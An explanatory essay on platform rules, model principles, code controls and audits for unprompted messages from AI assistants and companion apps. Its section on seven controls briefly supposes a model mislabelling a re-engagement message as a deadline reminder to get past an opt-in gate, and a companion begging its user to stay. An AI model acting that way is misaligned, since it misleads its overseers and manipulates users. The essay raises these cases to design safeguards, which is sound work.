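In practice, most limits on unprompted contact with adults come from phone makers, messaging platforms and app companies. Apple, Google and Meta restrict how apps and businesses may contact people, but their rules leave gaps.

### Permission on the phone

An iPhone app normally needs its user's permission before it can show alerts. According to Apple's *Asking permission to use notifications*, the phone prompts the user the first time an app requests permission, records the answer, and never prompts again. The app specifies whether it wants to show alerts, play sounds or put a badge on its icon, so the permission limits the form of notifications but not their subject. Someone who agrees because she wants essay reminders has also allowed messages such as "I missed you today."

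Apple also lets developers use provisional authorisation, which the phone grants without asking the user. The app's messages then go silently into the list of past notifications, without lighting up the lock screen, and come with buttons to keep them or turn them off. People can judge the messages from experience, but they have to opt out if they don't want them.

Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, which apps must meet to be listed in its app store, put more weight on what a notification is about. Developers may not use notifications for promotions or direct marketing unless the user has explicitly opted in within the app and can opt out there. Apps must also work without notifications. In *Push Notifications Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer asks for help after reviewers rejected an app for breaking this rule.

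Reviewers can check in minutes whether an app works without notifications, but they can't easily check what it will send months later. When Apple still banned all advertising by notification, some developers ignored the ban and Apple didn't enforce it, according to the Pixel Envy blog post *Apple Formally Begins Permitting Ads in Push Notifications*. A companion app's "How was your day?" also probably doesn't count as a promotion. And because Apple's guidelines generally let apps reward users for actions inside the app, they may permit the virtual currency that Linky and Paradot offered for turning notifications on.

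Google's rules are similar. Since Android 13, a newly installed app can't send notifications until the user agrees, according to Google's *Notification runtime permission*. Google advises developers to ask when the purpose is clear, such as just after someone has ordered food. The main gap is that when a phone upgrades to Android 13, the system automatically grants permission to apps that could already send notifications, so their users may never be asked.

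Calls are another gap in Android's notification permission. An app that registers with the phone as managing its own calls may show incoming-call notifications without that permission. A companion app with a voice feature might qualify, and its character could then call a user who had refused notifications.

### Business messages on WhatsApp and Messenger

Meta's rules for businesses are stricter than the phone makers' rules for apps. Under Meta's *WhatsApp Business Messaging Policy*, a business may message someone only if that person has given it a phone number or username and opted in. It must start the conversation with a template that WhatsApp has approved. Once the person replies, the business may write freely for 24 hours, and each new message from the person restarts that period. The business must honour a request to stop, even one made outside WhatsApp, such as in a shop.

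The template rule lets someone read the opening message before a million people get it. But any reply opens the window, and a model can then write anything WhatsApp's general rules allow. On Messenger, even an emoji reaction to a message opens the window, according to Meta's *Messenger Platform and IG Messaging API policy*.

Businesses are responsible for getting people's permission to contact them on WhatsApp, and Meta may later review how they got it. Meta recommends separate permission for each category of message and for calls, but does not require it. A shop can therefore get permission once for both delivery updates and special offers.

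WhatsApp also limits how many marketing templates a person receives from all businesses combined, which no single business could do. Meta's *Per-user marketing template message limits* explains that the cap adapts to how often the person has recently read such messages and how full their inbox is. A combined limit helps when twenty senders each restrict only their own messages and the total is still annoying. But the cap treats an opened message as a welcome one, so people who open messages out of worry may get more of them. The cap is inactive in the European Economic Area, Britain, Japan and South Korea, and WhatsApp doesn't deliver marketing templates to American numbers.

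A separate limit applies to each sender. According to Meta's *Messaging Limits*, a business can raise its limit to 2,000 by verifying its identity or building a record of well-rated messages, and Meta checks message quality before approving the increase. This makes it harder for a new sender to contact a huge list on its first day.

Messenger's reply window is also usually 24 hours, but it can last seven days if the person wrote after clicking an advertisement. After the window closes, businesses can still write for specific purposes, such as a delivery update, or pay to send a message marked "Sponsored" to anyone with an open conversation. Meta's 2025 guidelines for AI Studio gave its own chatbots more time than businesses had, allowing a follow-up within 14 days.

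Messenger's one-time notification is the best designed of these permissions. A shopper asks to be told when a pair of shoes is back in stock, and the shop gets a token that lets it send one message and expires within a year. An assistant could treat a request like "tell me if the exam room changes" the same way.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies also publish principles for how their models should behave. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI writes that it wants responses to benefit the user, and doesn't want models to optimise for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, its public description of intended model behaviour, in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI bases the document on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency,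 human agency, and care. A new part covers how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to work out what people want.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic hopes that people will return to Claude as they do to a good friend, because it does them good and not out of compulsion. THE Journal reported in September that Microsoft's draft code of conduct ranks human control above finishing a task and would require its models to fail a task rather than work around a rule. Applied to unprompted contact, this would require a model to drop even a good message once it had reached the user's cap.

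These principles would rule out a companion that begs its user to stay. They help less with a polite check-in, where care for the user may conflict with respect for her agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, and so teaching a model little about difficult cases.

A bigger limitation is that a product team usually decides when the model runs. If a program starts the model only for users who haven't used the product recently, the company is running a re-engagement campaign, however kind and honest each message is. Limits on contact therefore have to cover the rules that trigger the model as well as the model itself.

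### Seven controls and how they fail

The controls below all work best in program code, because a model may not follow its prompt.

**Opt-in by purpose.** The company stores a yes or no for each combination of purpose and channel, such as deadline reminders by push notification, and the code blocks any message without a matching yes. This fails if the model labels its own messages, since it could label "Ready for another chat about chemistry?" as a deadline reminder. Developers can prevent this by having the trigger determine the label, so that any message triggered by a user's absence is labeled as re-engagement. Requests for permission can also become a nuisance. Meta's *Marketing Messages* limits a business to one request per person per week with the same title, so a business could send a second request under a new title.

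A **frequency cap** counts the messages sent to each person and blocks more once the count reaches a limit, which nobody should treat as a target. With a cap of three per calendar day, a person could get three messages just before midnight and three just after. Counting over the past 24 hours would block the last three. The count must also cover the whole product, or a user with six characters may get six times the limit. A careless system may use up the allowance on trivia and then block a useful message, so notices that the user requested should have a separate allowance.

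To enforce **quiet hours**, the gate checks the recipient's local time at delivery and holds or drops any message that falls within them. This goes wrong when people travel or work nights. The gate can also release every held message at eight in the morning, including a reminder about a train that left at seven, so each one needs a fresh decision in the morning. Yang's design does this, but it also has an optional limit on how long the system can stay silent. If that limit requires a message during quiet hours, the system prompts the model for one as soon as they end. A user who switched on both settings might regularly wake up to a message with no useful content.

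**Stopping after no reply.** After one or two unanswered messages, the code blocks further contact until the person writes again. Meta's guidelines for AI Studio bots included such a rule. It suits friendly check-ins but not daily briefings, which nobody replies to, or calls to frail people, where no answer may mean an emergency. The rule also needs a strict definition of a reply, because the messages will start again if opening the app or writing "no thanks" resets the count. Yang's design limits how long the system can stay silent, so the rule would have to be part of the permission check. Otherwise, that limit would force the system to send another message to someone who had ignored the last one.

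A model can interpret a request like "please, not about my mother", but the program should store the result as a block that the model can't lift. If the model misreads the request, the block may be too narrow or too wide. The system can reduce that risk by confirming what it stored ("I won't write to you about your mother again") and by putting a "stop these" button next to each message, which requires no interpretation. When the meaning is unclear, the wider block is safer because the user can undo it. Refusals can also get lost between channels or when data is deleted. If a person asks a company to delete all their data and it also deletes the record of their refusal, a sales agent may call them again from the next list the company buys. To prevent this, the company has to keep a scrambled version of the number, only to block it.

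**Each message should state why it was sent.** Hanna's reminder might end, "You asked for this on Monday." The program has to take the reason from its record of what triggered the message, because the model may not have that information. A vague reason, such as "based on your activity", technically meets the requirement but doesn't help her understand why she was contacted. A precise reason may reveal too much on a lock screen, so the phone should show it only after she unlocks it. The requirement also puts some pressure on the company, since few product managers would want to send "You are getting this because you haven't opened the app for ten days". That reluctance is a good reason to reconsider the message.

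**Pending messages that the user can see and cancel.** Yang requires that people can inspect planned messages, the reasons for them, scheduled wake-ups and decisions to stay silent, and can revoke planned contact. His prototype shows a queue of planned messages beside the chat. For a message planned days ahead, the queue lists only a time and a purpose, because the model has not written the message yet. A system that wakes the model at regular intervals may have no queue, since the model decides at each wake-up whether to send a message. A cancellation also has to count as a refusal. Otherwise the model may notice the same event, such as an exam, at the next wake-up and plan the same message again.

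Strangers can't use most of these controls. Ferreira distinguishes an agent's principal, on whose behalf it acts and who can withdraw its mandate, from its owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. Someone who gets a sales call is neither, so someone else must act for them. Ferreira argues that every agent needs an identifiable owner with an effective power to stop it, whoever it works for. For cold outreach, the owner should also have to accept refusals from people who never gave the agent any authority, and pass those refusals to every campaign the owner runs.

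### What an audit needs

An auditor has to see the messages a system held back as well as those it sent. The basic record is a log with one line for each time the system could have made contact. Each line gives the trigger, the purpose, the stored facts the model used, the rule that allowed or blocked the message, the channel, and what the person did next. Ferreira also wants a record of when an agent holds back. A system that checks every thirty minutes whether to make contact produces 48 lines per user per day, or 48 million for a million users, which a computer can easily store and search.

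With such a log, an auditor can count the messages sent to people who had already refused contact for that purpose, the messages triggered by a person's absence, and the messages sent during quiet hours. The first and last counts should be zero. The log can't show whether a message was kind, and the company could leave entries out. An auditor can test for gaps by comparing the log with independent records, such as a phone company's count of calls.

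Auditors can use test accounts to check the system without relying on the company's records. They set up matched accounts and vary one thing at a time. Some go silent for three, ten or thirty days, some answer warmly, and some refuse further contact, bluntly or politely and in several languages. If the accounts that refused still get messages, the opt-out has failed.

Even if none of 60 test accounts gets a message after refusing contact, the true failure rate could be nearly 5%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 accounts with no such messages. Test accounts also need a realistic history. The testers who examined ChatGPT's alerts to parents got them only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversation, and an AI companion might likewise wait a month before it starts to write first.

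### Withholding messages at random

To learn what would have happened without a message, the company has to withhold some messages at random, as in a micro-randomised trial. Logs and test accounts can't show this.

Suppose that an app finds 10,000 moments at which its rules allow a re-engagement message, each for a different person. It sends the message at a random half of them. Within a day, 600 of the 5,000 people who got one open the app (12%), and so do 500 of the 5,000 who got nothing (10%). The difference is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of

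√(0.12 × 0.88 / 5,000 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0063,

or about 0.63 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation and the messages do bring people back. Without the withheld half, the company might have credited them with all 600 returns, although about 500 of those people would have come anyway. Each extra return took 50 messages.

None of this shows that people welcomed the messages, so the company needs a second measure. The extra hundred people may have been glad of the nudge, or they may have come back out of guilt or curiosity. Most of the other 4,900 gained nothing, and some were presumably annoyed.

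The company could add a one-tap question, "Did you want this message?", to 1,000 of the 5,000 messages. Suppose 400 people answer and 120 of them say yes. That is 30%, above the 20% threshold in the earlier example of a student's reminder, where a wanted message was worth 4 and an unwanted one was worth −1. But the true share could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the 600 people who didn't answer wanted the message, to 72%, if all of them did. At 12%, the company shouldn't have sent it.

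When someone in the half that got no messages next opens the app, the company could also show them the message it held back and ask whether they would have wanted it. This misses people who never come back, so the company should also compare how many people in each half deleted the app or turned off its notifications.

To detect slower harm, such as users who gradually stop reading anything, a company also needs a group of users that it does not contact unprompted for months. Meta has set up a similar group on Messenger. According to Meta's *Experiments*, from February 2024 about 1% of Messenger users were to get no marketing templates from any business unless they had recently been in contact with that business, and businesses could not ask for exceptions. Meta wanted to learn how messages affect users' experience and engagement. For an assistant with a million users, 1% would be 10,000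 people, enough to detect fairly small differences.

Some messages should be exempt from random withholding. Withholding a reminder that someone asked for breaks a promise. Health and safety warnings should also be exempt, and any experiment that withholds them should include only people who have knowingly joined.

### Who could look, and what the logs reveal

Several kinds of auditor are possible, and each would miss something.

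| Auditor | What they can examine | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | The full log, the code and the experiments | Findings that would cost the company users |
| An outside firm that the company pays | Samples, rules and internal controls | Whatever the company doesn't hand over |
| Apple, Google or Meta, as the platform | Delivery counts, and in some cases blocks and complaints | Why a message went out |
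| Researchers with test accounts | Every message to their own accounts | Withheld messages and everybody else's |
| A regulator with a legal order | Whatever the order covers | Changes made after the answers arrive |
| The user | Their own log | Patterns across users |

Platforms already act on some of the information they can see. For example, Meta may limit how many messages a WhatsApp business can send if many people block or report it. But a platform that also runs its own chatbots is poorly placed to judge them.

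California's audits will look at policies and internal controls. The version of the bill an Assembly committee analysed in July 2026 also required the attorney general to set up a way for qualified researchers to study anonymised, aggregated audit data. That data would be enough to count messages sent after a refusal, but not to check whether a companion that wrote "I have something to tell you" had anything to tell. For that, somebody has to read the message next to the stored notes.

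A complete log can reveal more about a user than the chat history, because it also contains what the system inferred and decided not to mention. Hanna's log might include "seems anxious, no message sent" forty times in an exam month. An employer, a jealous partner with her phone, or a lawyer in a divorce could learn a lot from it.

Most of the questions above can be answered without the text of the messages, so the company can store short codes for the trigger, the purpose and the rule, and keep full text only for a small random sample. If 2% of messages break a rule, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them, enough to notice the problem. The sample will probably miss a fault that affects one message in 100,000, so complaints and refusals need their own review. The company should delete the text after a few months. An auditor who comes every two years would then have only the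 latest sample to work from, unless staff or an outside firm had regularly reviewed the earlier ones and kept the results.

Users should be able to read their own log and delete everything in it except any record that they refused contact. That record must be kept, but with only the data needed to honor the refusal.

### The objection that limits suppress help

One objection to these controls is that each will sometimes block a message that somebody needed. The best evidence for unprompted contact supports this objection. Jerome Motto's letters went to people who had refused further treatment, and asked for no answer. A strict opt-in rule would have prevented the first letter, and a rule against writing again after no reply could have ended the series there. Quiet hours could delay news of a child in hospital.

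These cases are good reasons to set the rules by purpose, but exemptions should depend on the sender's conduct and on trial results, because a companion app that writes daily and sells subscriptions could claim one by calling its messages care. A hospital that writes to its former patients a few times a year, in words a clinician has approved, and earns nothing from replies could reasonably be exempt from both rules. Users can also make their own exceptions, for instance by letting messages about one relative through at any hour.

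A cap on everyday messages can preserve most of their value if the system ranks them sensibly. With the same values of 4 for a wanted message and −1 for an unwanted one, a message with probability *p* of being wanted is worth 5*p* − 1 on average. Suppose a week offers five possible messages with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.25. They are worth 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.25, a total of 8.25. Sending only the best three preserves 7.5 of this, or 91%, while sending three at random preserves 60% on average. A real system does somewhat worse than the ideal because it must decide whether to send a message before it knows which others will come up later in the week.

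Random withholding also lets a company test the complaint on its own users. It can cap one group at three messages a week and another at six, then ask both groups a month later what they missed and which messages they didn't need. If people under the tighter cap missed more deadlines or appointments, the company would have a good argument for raising that cap.
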